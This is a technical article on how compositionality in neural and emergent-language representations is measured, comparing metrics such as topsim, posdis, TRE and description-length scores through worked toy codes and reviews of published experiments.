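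High scores can also come from noise. A random representation with half as many coordinates as samples had an MCC of 0.83, because when there are many coordinates, some will correlate with a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of coordinates exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates per vector, staying below that limit would require more than 40,000 samples, and researchers often have a few hundred. Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every metric on a random representation of the same size for comparison.

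R² stayed near zero for random representations and was not sensitive to correlations between factors, which makes it the safest of the three main metrics in those conditions. But it can't distinguish a rotated code from an aligned one. If a representation has exactly as many coordinates as there are independent numerical factors, a perfect R² means that the representation is a linear function of the factors, and so additive. With more coordinates, as in most neural networks, the extra ones can contain any interaction between factors, so a perfect R² shows only that the factors are linearly decodable.

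## Why do the measures disagree on the same code?

Each measure compares a representation with a particular idea of how parts combine, so a code can follow an exact rule and still score poorly on some measures. Three codes for the same four pictures illustrate this.

| Picture | Code C | Code X | Code R |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | ax | ax | xa |
| red square | ay | ay | ay |
| blue circle | bx | by | bx |
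| blue square | by | bx | by |

Code C writes a colour letter and then a shape letter. Code X swaps C's last two messages. The first letter still gives the colour, but "x" now means circle after "a" and square after "b". Code R reverses the letters in C's first message. In all three codes each picture has its own message, so a listener who knows the code can always identify the picture.

| Measure | Code C | Code X | Code R |
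|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context independence | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Additive squared error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every measure gives C a perfect score. Positional disentanglement (posdis) then ranks X above R, while the other four rank R above X.

### The arithmetic

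Topographic similarity (topsim) depends on the six pairs of pictures.

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edit distance in C | Edit distance in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |

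In every column, the four 1s share rank 2.5 and the two 2s share rank 5.5. The average rank is 3.5, so each 1 has a deviation of −1 and each 2 has a deviation of +2. For C, the ranks match exactly, so the correlation is 1. For X, the products of the paired deviations add up to 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −6. The squared deviations in each column add up to 12, so the correlation is −6/12 = −0.5.

For posdis, the first letter of X scores 1 because it carries 1 bit about colour and nothing about shape. The second letter is "x" for two pictures that differ in both colour and shape, so it carries no information about either attribute alone and scores 0. The average is 0.5. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) is also 0.5, because the counts of "a" and "b" each score 1 and the counts of "x" and "y" each score 0.

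The additive error treats each letter as a one-hot vector. In X, the coordinate for "x" in second place is 1 for the red circle and the blue square and 0 for the other two pictures. This is the same pattern as in the card-game example for tree reconstruction error, so the best sum of part vectors again predicts 0.5 for every picture, which leaves a squared error of 0.25. The same is true of the coordinate for "y", so the total error is 0.5 per picture.

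Code R has a low posdis because its first position holds "x", "a", "b" and "b". That position has an entropy of 1.5 bits and carries 1 bit about colour and 0.5 bit about shape, so it scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.33. The second position scores the same. Bosdis ignores order, so its value stays the same when a message is reversed.

### Nine hand-built protocols

Korbak and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a larger scale, focusing on the distinction between trivial and non-trivial compositionality. In a trivially compositional language, the meaning of a phrase is the intersection of the meanings of its words. For example, a blue circle is anything that is both blue and a circle. Much of natural language doesn't work this way. A good cook is not simply a good person who cooks, and the biggest apple may not be a big thing.

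Nine protocols were written to describe 25 colours and 25 shapes. One is trivially compositional, six are non-trivially compositional, and two are baselines with no rule. The holistic baseline gives every object its own arbitrary message, while the random baseline can give two objects the same message. In the published samples, the random protocol uses "fb" for both a gold square and a red rectangle. The table shows more of the samples, with boxes instead of squares for the negation protocol.

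| Protocol | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square | Green circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially compositional | hf | hi | jf | ji |
| Negation | ax | a!x | cx | c!x |
| Order-sensitive | dd | da | cd | ca |
| Entangled | ii | jd | dd | if |
| Rotated | di | ef | bf | dh |
| Diagonal | dd | jj | jd | hj |
| Holistic | ia | hj | gc | hg |

In the negation protocol, "x" means box and "!" means "not", so "!x" ("not a box") means circle. No set of objects could be the meaning of "!", so the meaning of "!x" can't be an intersection. In the order-sensitive protocol, "da" means blue circle and "ad" means yellow square.

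The entangled protocol assigns numbers to colours and shapes, and its two letters encode the difference and the sum of those numbers, as in the discrete rotation described earlier. If blue and square are 0 and green and circle are 1, then a blue circle and a green square both have a sum of 1, so both messages end in "d". Neither letter stands for a colour or a shape. The rotated protocol also uses a difference and a sum, and its sample messages are the entangled ones with the letters renamed. The diagonal protocol resembles phrases such as "low brightness" or "high contrast", in which one word gives a property and the other its intensity.

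The sixth non-trivial protocol depends on context. Its input specifies whether the listener needs the colour, the shape or both. For a blue square, the message is "e" for the colour, "c" for the shape and "ec" for both.

Korbak and colleagues scored the protocols with seven measures. Five were topsim, posdis, bosdis, context independence, and tree reconstruction error (TRE) with fitted matrices. The sixth was conflict count, which pairs each position with one attribute, takes the most frequent meaning of each letter in that position, and counts the exceptions. Code C has no conflicts, while code X has two, because "x" and "y" each occur once with a circle and once with a square. Conflict count is undefined when the message length differs from the number of attributes, so it can't score the negation and context-sensitive protocols. The seventh measure was the accuracy of a new receiver network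 on objects it had not been trained on.

Nearly all the measures gave the trivially compositional protocol a high score and the two baselines low ones. Only TRE gave high scores to all six non-trivial protocols. Topsim, posdis, bosdis, context independence and conflict count detected compositionality only in the simplest cases, such as negation and order-sensitivity. The new receiver also did poorly on every non-trivial protocol except the order-sensitive one. Korbak and colleagues conclude that most measures score non-trivially compositional protocols as if they were not compositional, probably because the measures' designers had the trivial kind in mind.

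A score is "high" here if the protocol's error is closer to that of the trivially compositional protocol than to those of the holistic and random ones. This definition is relative because TRE has no fixed scale apart from its minimum of zero, and the seven measures have different ranges.

A high score doesn't show that TRE has detected a protocol's special feature either. In the negation protocol, "circle" is a primitive, so the fit can learn "!x" as a single piece that means circle. The result would be the same if the word for circle were "zq" and the language had no negation.

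### Why code X still fails

TRE does not always recognize non-trivial compositionality. Code X follows an exact rule, and its second letter mixes colour and shape as the letters of the entangled protocol do, yet its additive squared error is 0.5. Fitted matrices cannot reduce this error, because colours and shapes never swap places in the tree.

The entangled protocol does better partly because Korbak and colleagues use cross-entropy instead of squared error. In their version, the part vectors add up to a number for each possible letter in each position. A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, with most of the probability going to the highest number. The sums therefore only have to give the correct letter the highest number by a wide margin, rather than reproduce a 1 and several 0s.

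A sum of part vectors can do this for the entangled protocol's second letter. Let s be the colour's number plus the shape's, and let k be the number that a letter stands for. Give each letter the value

2ks − k² = s² − (k − s)²

The right-hand side is largest when k equals s, so the correct letter always gets the highest value. The left-hand side is additive, because 2ks is 2k times the colour's number plus 2k times the shape's. For a green circle, with s = 2, the letters for 1, 2 and 3 get the values 3, 4 and 3. Multiplying all the values by 10 gives the correct letter a probability very close to 1. The same method works for the difference, so the error can be made as close to zero as we like.

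Squared error leads to the opposite conclusion. Korbak and colleagues print 25 entangled messages, one for each combination of five colours and five shapes. With one-hot letters and additive composition, the messages have an average squared error of 1.47. Shuffling them among the objects gives an expected error of 1.15. By this standard, the entangled code is less compositional than a random arrangement of the same messages. Its posdis is exactly 0 and its topsim is −0.35.

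Code X fails under both kinds of error. For the second letter to come out right, "x" needs a higher value than "y" for the red circle and the blue square, and a lower one for the other two pictures. Call the difference between the two values g. Since g is a sum of a colour part and a shape part,

g(red circle) + g(blue square) = g(red square) + g(blue circle)

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. The best fit gives "x" and "y" equal probability, so the cross-entropy can't fall below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) per message. For code C it can approach zero.

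The baselines do not help X. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four pictures, eight give each attribute its own letter, as C does, and have no additive error. The other 16 have the same error as X, so no arrangement of its messages has a larger error.

The relevant difference between X and the printed entangled messages is that X's numbering wraps around. If red and circle are 0 and blue and square are 1, "x" stands for a sum of 0 and also for a sum of 2. The formula for the entangled protocol allows wrapping too, but the printed messages have ten letters for five colours and five shapes, so no letter has to stand for two different sums. Wrapping causes the same failure on larger grids. With 25 colours, 25 shapes and a letter that encodes their sum modulo 25, the best additive fit predicts that letter no better than chance, which is 1 in 25.

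The finding about TRE therefore holds for the protocols that Korbak and colleagues built, but not for every code with an exact rule. It depends as much on the error measure they chose as on their composition function.

### Agreement in trained networks

Hand-built codes show that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do in practice. Chaabouni and colleagues computed three measures for every emergent language whose networks had learned the game. The rank correlations were 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.38 between topsim and bosdis, and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis.

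The correlation between topsim and posdis is only 0.08, so a language's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. All three correlations are still statistically significant, which Chaabouni and colleagues find reassuring because the measures are meant to capture the same property.

Two of their miniature languages show how this can happen. Both describe two attributes with four values each, using three symbols, and both have a topsim of 0.75. The language with varying symbol order has a posdis of 0.43 and a bosdis of 1, while the other has a posdis of 0.79 and a bosdis of 0.13. The two disentanglement scores therefore rank the languages in opposite orders, while topsim ranks them equally.

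The correlation of 0.38 may also overstate the agreement between topsim and bosdis. Chaabouni and colleagues found that both scores fall as the number of possible messages grows, and that number varied widely across the games that produced their languages. Two measures that both depend on the number of possible messages will correlate across such games even if they have little else in common.

Pooling results from different games can reverse a correlation. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) compared topsim, posdis, bosdis and a variant of posdis on ten runs. In five runs the listener reconstructed the input, and in the other five it picked the input out from alternatives. The correlations across all ten runs often had the opposite sign to those within each type of game. Five runs are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the reversal is a good reason not to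 rely on pooled figures.

Agreement can be much closer within a single game. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), two agents communicated about two physical properties that were not directly visible. Across 80 runs that differed only in random seed, topsim and posdis correlated at 0.669. The runs fell into two groups, with posdis either above 0.4 or below 0.3. Two measures can correlate well on such data by separating the same two groups, even if they rank the languages within each group differently.

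### Five measures on five datasets

*CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) compared posdis, bosdis and context independence with two other measures. Concept best matching finds the one-to-one pairing of words with concepts that produces the most matches. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much information whole messages carry about whole descriptions, corrected for chance.

In their main game, the sender gets a set of objects that fit the same description, such as "red triangle", and the receiver has to find another object that fits it. Their training method teaches the networks single concepts first and combinations afterwards. They report five correlations between measures:

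| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Context independence and concept best matching | 0.89 |
| Bosdis and context independence | 0.86 |
| AMI and concept best matching | 0.76 |
| AMI and context independence | 0.70 |
| Bosdis and concept best matching | 0.69 |

These figures are far higher than those of Chaabouni and colleagues, but they cover only five of the ten possible pairs, and none of the five includes posdis. Carmeli and colleagues consider posdis less relevant to their experiments because they don't assume that position in a message has meaning. The experiments also include codes ranging from nearly perfect to nearly random, and most measures can distinguish such extremes.

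The measures disagree on two of the datasets. One consists of synthetic objects with five attributes of ten values each. After both stages of training, the code for these objects scored 1.00 on context independence, concept best matching and AMI, and 0.98 on bosdis, but only 0.05 on posdis. The sender had learned one word for each concept but did not keep the words in a fixed order, much like code R.

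The other dataset presents the same five attributes as QR codes, where changing one attribute does not alter the pattern in any simple way. Here AMI was 0.96, while concept best matching was 0.17 and context independence and bosdis were both 0.01. In one example, two descriptions differed only in the last attribute, ceramic or leather, but their messages had no words in common. One message used words 37, 1, 32, 43 and 38, and the other used words 13, 27, 25, 34 and 36.

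AMI is high in this case because it treats each message as a single label. Any code with a different message for every description scores close to 1, whatever the messages are made of. If each picture occurred several times in the data, codes C and X would both have an AMI of 1. AMI therefore measures whether a code distinguishes its inputs, which a compositional code and an arbitrary one can do equally well.

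### Low error and distance

Andreas proved a result, Proposition 1, about the relationship between TRE and distances. It uses the tree edit distance Δ, which counts the parts one would have to replace, add or remove to turn one derivation into another. Replacing one primitive with another counts as 1. Suppose that TRE(x) is at most ε for every input, and that the distance δ between representations meets three conditions:

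1. The fitted codes of any two primitives are at most 1 apart.
2. The fitted code of each primitive is at most 1 away from the code that changes nothing when combined with another (zero, in the case of addition).
3. The distance between two combinations is no greater than the distance between their left parts plus the distance between their right parts.

Then for any two inputs x and x′ with derivations d and d′,

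δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε

The proof bounds the distance between f(x) and f(x′) by adding three distances. Each representation is at most ε from its approximation, which gives two of them. The third, between the two approximations, is at most Δ, because under the three conditions each edit to the derivation moves the approximation by at most 1.

Code X reaches this limit. Let δ be half the L1 distance, so that messages that differ in one letter are 1 apart. The best additive fit leaves an error of 0.5 on each picture, so 2ε is 1. The red circle and the blue circle differ in one primitive, so their messages, "ax" and "by", can be at most 2 apart, and they are exactly 2 apart.

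The proposition limits how far apart representations can be, but not how close together. Andreas points out that a low TRE therefore doesn't guarantee high topographic similarity, since very different derivations can share a representation. For example, a code that represents arithmetic expressions by their results represents both 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 as 6.

The same thing can happen with pictures. Let red and circle be 0, let blue and square be 1, and represent each picture by the sum of its two numbers. The red circle is 0, the red square and the blue circle are both 1, and the blue square is 2. TRE with addition is 0. The two pairs of pictures that differ in both attributes have distances of 2 and 0, the largest and smallest of any pair. These cancel out in the correlation, so topsim is 0.

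The measures disagree even when no two pictures share a code. If square is 0.9 instead of 1, the four codes are 0, 0.9, 1 and 1.9, and TRE and topsim are both still 0.

A high topsim doesn't guarantee a low TRE either. The code "axp", "ayq", "bxr", "bys", in which the last letter is arbitrary, has a topsim of 1 but an additive squared error of 0.25. Its posdis is 0.67 because the last position gives equal information about both attributes.

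### What each measure assumes

*Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021) points out that posdis and bosdis assume that a message divides into groups of symbols that each represent one attribute. This is only one kind of compositional code. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology* similarly notes that a compositional code need not join its pieces end to end, and that the usual measures don't directly test whether it does.

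The measures also differ in which changes to a code leave their scores the same. Reversing one message turns C into R, which doesn't affect bosdis but lowers posdis to 0.33. Two measures will disagree about any code that differs from a perfect one by a change that affects only one of their scores. For inputs with a fixed set of attributes, the table lists the main requirements and assumptions of each measure, and the main changes that don't affect its score.

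| Measure | What the researcher supplies | Assumed composition function | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRE with addition and squared error | Derivations | A sum of one vector per part | Rotating all the vectors, or adding the same vector to each |
| TRE with fitted matrices and L1 distance | Derivations | A weighted sum that can depend on a part's place in the tree | Reordering the positions in the same way in every message |
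| TRE with fitted matrices and cross-entropy | Derivations | A sum of values for each letter, after which the highest value wins | Renaming the letters within a position |
| Tensor product fit | Fillers and a role scheme | A sum of filler-role bindings, followed by a linear map | Rotating all the vectors; for substitution accuracy, any error that the decoder ignores |
| Topsim | A distance between inputs and a distance between representations | None, but inputs with shared parts should have nearby codes | Anything that preserves the ranking of distances, such as adding a different arbitrary letter to each message |
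| Mutual information gap | Attribute values | One coordinate per attribute | Reordering the coordinates |
| Posdis | Attribute values | Each position depends on one attribute | Renaming the letters within a position, or reordering the positions in the same way in every message |
| Bosdis | Attribute values | The count of each symbol depends on one attribute | Reordering the symbols within any message |
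| Context independence | Concepts present in each input | One symbol per concept | Reordering the symbols within any message |
| AMI | A description of each input | None | Replacing each distinct message with any other distinct message |

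## Can compositionality be measured without fixing the composition function in advance?

Measures disagree largely because they assume different rules for combining parts. Code X, for example, follows an exact rule but has a high error when the measure assumes addition. One response is to search for the composition function along with the part codes and keep whichever function fits best. But if the search allows any function, it almost always finds a good fit, so a good fit is not evidence that the representation is compositional.

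### A table that fits any code

In Remark 2, Andreas considers datasets in which every input has its own derivation. A lookup table can then serve as a composition function that gives a tree reconstruction error (TRE) of zero, whatever the network's representations are. For example, suppose a network gives four pictures the random messages "qk", "zt", "mf" and "ze". Let the part codes be "aa" for red, "bb" for blue, "cc" for circle and "dd" for square, and define the composition function ∗ as follows.

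| Left part | Right part | Result of ∗ |
|---|---|---|
| aa (red) | cc (circle) | qk |
| aa (red) | dd (square) | zt |
| bb (blue) | cc (circle) | mf |
| bb (blue) | dd (square) | ze |

This meets Montague's condition, because the same ∗ applies to every picture and uses only the codes of the parts. But the part codes can be any distinct labels, and knowing three rows of the table doesn't help predict the fourth.

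Many photographs in a set may share a derivation. The table has to give every photograph of a red circle the same vector, so some error usually remains. With squared error, the best entry is the average vector for red circles, and the error is the spread around that average. This spread comes from whatever the derivation leaves out, such as lighting, and doesn't measure how colour combines with shape.

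Andreas concludes that "some pre-commitment to a restricted composition function is essentially inevitable".

### How much flexibility is too much?

A composition function can be too flexible without being a table. Korbak and colleagues computed TRE for their nine hand-built protocols with three composition functions:

- additive: θ + θ′
- linear: Aθ + Bθ′
- nonlinear: W tanh(Uθ + Vθ′ + b) + c

Here θ and θ′ are the codes of the two parts. The search fits these codes together with all the other matrices and vectors. The nonlinear function is a small neural network with 50 hidden units, and its tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

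The nonlinear function gave low errors even to the random and holistic protocols, which have no rule, and a poor score to the context-sensitive protocol, which has one. Changing the training settings did not alter these results.

Code X shows where the extra flexibility comes from. Its second letter is "x" for the red circle and the blue square, and "y" for the other two pictures. Let red and circle be 0, let blue and square be 1, and let s be the sum of a picture's two numbers. Two hidden units can compute

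tanh(s − 0.5) − tanh(s − 1.5)

which is 0.44 when s is 0 or 2, and 0.92 when s is 1. The output layer only has to rescale these values to get the second letter right, which no sum of part vectors can do. This seems like an improvement, since code X does follow a rule. But with three hidden units the network can give the four pictures any four vectors at all, so it would fit random codes equally well.

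The additive and linear functions gave similar results because, in these inputs, colours are always on the left of the tree and shapes on the right. The linear function's code for a red circle is Aη_red + Bη_circle. If we define new part vectors η′_red = Aη_red and η′_circle = Bη_circle, addition gives the same code. The linear function also equals addition when A and B are identity matrices, so the two functions have the same lowest possible error. This equivalence would not hold for ordered pairs of colours, where the same colour can occur in both positions.

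### Scoring on combinations outside the fit

One remedy is to fit the part codes and the composition function on some combinations and compute the error on held-out ones. A lookup table has no entries for the held-out combinations, and if the code is arbitrary, a flexible network's predictions for them will be no better than guesses.

With the blue square left out of the fit, addition predicts

f(blue circle) + f(red square) − f(red circle)

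For code C, with messages "ax", "ay" and "bx", the prediction is correctly "by". For code X, with "ax", "ay" and "by", the prediction has the right first letter, but its second letter is 2y − x. The correct message is "bx", so the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. When all four pictures were in the fit, code X had an error of only 0.5 per picture. The three remaining pictures fit perfectly for both codes, so only the missing one distinguishes them.

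McCoy and colleagues applied the same principle when they left some filler-role pairs out of their tensor product fits. Elmoznino and colleagues treat this kind of score as a proxy for simplicity, because a simple function that fits the available data well is more likely to extend to new cases.

A poor score on new combinations can also be due to the learner. Korbak and colleagues trained a new receiver network on 80% of the objects, and it did badly on the rest even for the entangled protocol, whose two letters follow exact formulas. They suggest that a network needs more capacity or stronger built-in biases to extend such rules. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose a composition function but still has to choose a learner, and that choice affects the score.

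### Counting the bits in the rule

The other remedy is to allow any composition function and measure how much information it takes to describe it. Elmoznino and colleagues do this using Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y.

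If we know how often each item occurs, we can give common items shorter codes, and an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Specifying one of 64 equally likely objects therefore takes 6 bits.

Let Z be the table of a network's representations, with one row per input. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for a compositional Z first produces a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each input and then converts each sentence into a vector. The sentences, W, don't belong to any human language and the researcher doesn't supply them. They are whatever strings lead to the shortest program. A function g converts them into vectors, so it includes both the part codes and the composition function. The total length is

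K(Z) = min [K(p_w) + K(W | p_w) + K(g) + K(Z | W, g)]

where p_w is the probability distribution over sentences, and the minimum is over all choices of p_w, W and g.

| Term | What it describes | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| K(p_w) | How likely each sentence is | Words whose use depends heavily on their neighbours |
| K(W \| p_w) | The sentence for each input | Many inputs, or long and unusual sentences |
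| K(g) | The rule that turns sentences into vectors | Exceptions, or a separate entry for every sentence |
| K(Z \| W, g) | Corrections to the vectors that g produces | Noise, or continuous variation that discrete words miss |

TRE resembles the last term alone. The researcher fixes the parts by supplying derivations, restricts the rule by choosing ∗, and measures only the remaining error. The description-length approach adds the bits needed to describe the rule to the bits needed to correct its errors, so a more complicated rule shortens the total only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds.

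The score, which Elmoznino and colleagues call representational compositionality, is the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The denominator is the sum of the last two terms, so the ratio can also be written as

C(Z) = 1 + [K(p_w) + K(W | p_w)] / [K(g) + K(Z | W, g)]

The lowest value is 1. The score is high when the sentences contain a lot of information and it takes few bits to turn them into accurate vectors.

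A lookup table has a high K(g). With a vocabulary of 10 words and sentences of four words, it needs 10⁴ = 10,000 entries. If g instead gives each word its own vector and joins the vectors end to end, it needs only 10 entries and a short instruction. In general, for a vocabulary of size |V| and sentences of M words, the number of entries grows like |V|^M for the table and like |V| for the regular rule. Partly regular codes fall in between, because each exception adds to the length of g.

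The numerator deals with constant codes, which have a perfect TRE. If every input has the same vector, the sentences don't need to distinguish between inputs, so the first two terms are close to zero and C(Z) is close to its minimum.

### Tests on artificial representations

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested C(Z) on representations they generated themselves, so they knew the program behind each one and could calculate the four terms from formulas. In the standard setting, Z had 1,000 vectors of 64 numbers. Each sentence had 16 words from a vocabulary of 10, and each word had a vector of four numbers. The program joined these word vectors and added a little noise.

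They then changed one property at a time and compared C(Z) with topographic similarity (topsim), using Pearson correlation instead of rank correlation. In one test, they assigned vectors to groups of words instead of single words, so a word's contribution depended on its neighbours. In another, they built vectors by applying a grammar's rules up a parse tree, with a separate matrix for each rule.

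| Change | C(Z) | Topsim |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences | Rises | Falls |
| Larger vocabulary | Rises sharply, then falls | Falls throughout |
| More numbers per word vector | Falls | Rises |
| Vectors for larger groups of words | Falls | Falls |
| More grammar rules | Falls | Follows only loosely, with much more noise |

If we ignore the noise, we can calculate how grouping words changes C(Z). The 1,000 sentences take about 53,000 bits, and each number in the lookup table takes about 8.7 bits at the precision used. With one vector per word, the table has 40 numbers and C(Z) is about 154. With one vector per pair of words, it has 800 numbers and C(Z) is 8.6. With one vector per group of four, it has 160,000 numbers and C(Z) is 1.04.

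In that last case the table is larger than Z, which has 64,000 numbers. A program that writes out Z directly would be shorter, so the program that generated the data is not the shortest one and 1.04 is not the exact value of C(Z). The conclusion hardly changes, because the shorter program doesn't use sentences and gives a ratio of 1.

In these tests, C(Z) matches the intuitions of Elmoznino and colleagues better than topsim does, but some of those intuitions are debatable. One is that compositionality should fall when word vectors get longer, because more of the information in Z then comes from individual words and less from combining them. But the composition function is still concatenation, and apart from the noise, a sum of one vector for each word in each position would fit Z exactly at every length. C(Z) therefore measures how much a representation gains from combining parts as well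 as how regularly it combines them.

### Languages with known sentences

Finding the best W is the hardest part of the calculation. It is unnecessary when the sentences already exist, as they do in an emergent language or a human one. For a language L with sentences W^L, Elmoznino and colleagues define

C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W^L)

Here Z is what the sentences stand for. In the experiment with emergent languages, Z was a set of 64 objects with two attributes of eight values each, and each message had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. Listing the objects takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits. If the messages are arbitrary, decoding them requires a table of 64 six-bit entries, which also takes 384 bits, so C^L is 1. If each symbol stands for one value of one attribute, two tables of eight three-bit entries are enough. Together they take 48 bits, so C^L is 8 if we ignore the few extra instructions.

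A code can also follow a less obvious rule. Suppose the first symbol gives the first attribute and the second gives the sum of both attributes modulo 8. Adding part vectors can't predict the second symbol better than chance. But the decoding program needs only one extra step, a subtraction, so C^L would still be fairly high. In principle, C^L therefore solves the problem that code X poses for TRE.

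In practice, we don't know the length of the shortest decoding program. Elmoznino and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding, which sends the data in small batches. A network trains on the batches sent so far and predicts the next one. Better predictions need fewer bits to correct, and the total number of bits is the estimate. If the language has a simple rule, the network learns it early and the later batches need few bits.

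This method resembles scoring on new combinations, because the network has not trained on the batch it predicts. The two tests differ, though, in that most later messages described objects that had already appeared in the network's training data, since the data contained 50 messages per object.

The experiment compared ordinary training with iterated learning, which periodically resets the agents and trains them on the previous generation's messages. Ordinary training produced languages with a C^L of 1, the lowest possible score, and iterated learning raised the score. Topsim ranked the two methods in the same order. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that C^L is more informative because a value of 1 has a definite meaning, which is that the messages are arbitrary.

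That interpretation is justified only if the network would have found a rule if one existed. Prequential coding gives an upper bound on K(Z | W^L), so if K(Z) is known, the estimated C^L can be too low. A network that is slow to learn sums modulo 8 would make the code in the earlier example look arbitrary.

The experiment with human languages used 414,010 English image captions and their machine translations into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. For Z, Elmoznino and colleagues used a pretrained multilingual model's vectors for the translated sentences. They assumed K(Z) was equal for all four languages instead of estimating it, so they could compare the languages only with one another. The scores were about the same, with Japanese slightly higher. Topsim was close to zero for three of the languages and about −0.2 for Japanese, even though Japanese had the shortest prequential code.

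The topsim result is a good example of the measure missing regularity that a network can learn. The similarity of the C^L scores is weaker evidence about the languages, because the translation and embedding models may have had more training data for some languages than for others. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge this and left out English for that reason. They also kept the model's pretrained word vectors and retrained only the layers above them. The scores therefore reflect how the model builds sentence vectors from known words, but not how hard it is to learn what the words mean.

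### Is the score usable?

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. A researcher can find shorter programs but has no general way to prove that one is the shortest. Any practical compressor therefore gives only an upper bound. An estimate of C(Z) divides one upper bound by another, so it can be too high or too low.

C(Z) also lacks a tested general estimator. Elmoznino and colleagues propose training a discrete autoencoder, which turns each vector into a string of symbols and then reconstructs the vector from it. A second network would learn how likely each string is, and prequential coding would measure the complexity of this network and of the decoder. They did not carry this out, and they note that such autoencoders are often unstable and can collapse into trivial solutions. Their results for C(Z) therefore come only from data with a known generating program.

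They also accept that the estimate could depend on the network's architecture, the training settings and the amount of data. A linear fit involves fewer such choices, so it may be more stable. A researcher who assumes addition can also state exactly which codes that assumption excludes, while the biases of a neural compressor are much harder to specify.

The value of C(Z) also depends on how precisely the vectors are stored. In the artificial example with one vector per word, suppose each of the 64,000 numbers in Z needs a correction of 2 bits. The corrections add 128,000 bits to the denominator, and C(Z) falls from 154 to about 1.4. Recording one more decimal digit of the same noise adds about 3.3 bits to each correction and lowers C(Z) further, to about 1.16, even though the structure of the code hasn't changed.

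The score also depends on the number of inputs, because each new input adds a sentence to the numerator while the size of the rule stays the same. Without noise, the lookup table for groups of four words scores 1.04 on 1,000 inputs but about 39 on a million. Scores for different models are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of inputs and the same numerical precision.

### Structure that appears when parts are modelled together

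In a blog post, Elmoznino (2025) promised a newer definition that would apply to any form of data, including neural representations, music and physical objects. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) develops a definition of this general kind. It measures how much new structure becomes apparent when the parts of an object are modelled together instead of separately.

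The definition starts from a two-part description of an object x. One part is a model m, which captures the patterns in x, and the other contains the remaining details. The best model, m_x, is the one that makes the total shortest, and if several models tie, it is the simplest of them. If x consists of x_a followed by x_b, the novel compositional structure is

C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b)

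where m_a and m_b are the best models of the two parts. The score is the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole for someone who already has the models of the parts.

Suppose the same sequence of 20 symbols occurs once in each half of an otherwise random string. Neither half contains a repetition, so defining a name for the sequence would lengthen the description of either half. The whole string contains the sequence twice, so defining a name can save space. The new definition is in m_x but in neither m_a nor m_b, so the score is positive. If the halves are unrelated, the score is about zero, because m_x is just the two models side by side. The score is also about zero if both halves repeat the same pattern and their separate models already include it.

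A learned representation is produced by a mapping from pictures to vectors or messages, and the other measures test whether that mapping reflects the parts of the pictures. The 2026 definition applies to a single string or image and does not use inputs, derivations or meanings. Codes C and X use the same four messages for different pictures, so scoring each message by itself could not distinguish the two codes.

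"Compositional" also has a different meaning in the 2026 definition than in TRE. A code is perfectly compositional under TRE if the whole contains nothing beyond what the parts and the rule provide, but an object whose model follows directly from the models of its parts scores zero under the 2026 definition.

To test the definition, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) evolved strings of 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight to have high scores, using a compressor that replaces repeated sequences with named rules. For comparison, they evolved other strings to have as much structure of any kind as possible. Across ten runs, the strings selected for compositional structure had fewer and shorter rules, but the rules were more deeply nested. This supports the claim that the score rewards hierarchy rather than the total amount of structure. However, the compressor itself represents patterns as nested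 rules, so the test doesn't show that the same strings would score highly with a different compressor.

In a similar experiment with 64 × 64 images, the compositional images looked more unified, with repeated shapes and colours, while the comparison images often consisted of unrelated bands. This evidence is weaker because it comes from three runs and relies partly on visual impressions.

This definition is uncomputable too, and the practical scores are neither upper nor lower bounds on the true quantity. Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) have not established whether the scores stay stable when the compressor changes. The method does not require one to specify how the parts combine, but the result depends on how one divides the object into parts. Elmoznino and colleagues conjecture that the natural division is the one with the highest total score. In their experiments, however, they chose the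 divisions themselves, cutting strings into halves and images into quarters.

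## What do the scores show for pretrained models?

The compression-based scores have no tested estimator for large pretrained models. Researchers usually fix a simple composition function instead, most often addition, and check how closely it reproduces the model's vectors. Many of the resulting scores look impressive, with cosine similarities above 0.9. To interpret them, we need to know what a model without compositional structure would score.

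### Phrases built from two parts

In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) applied tree reconstruction error to the language models BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They collected 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a set of English texts with parse trees, and used the trees to split each phrase in two. For example, "green eggs and ham" splits into "green eggs" and "and ham". A language model produces a vector for any string of words, so they took the vectors of the parts from the model instead of searching for part codes as Andreas did.

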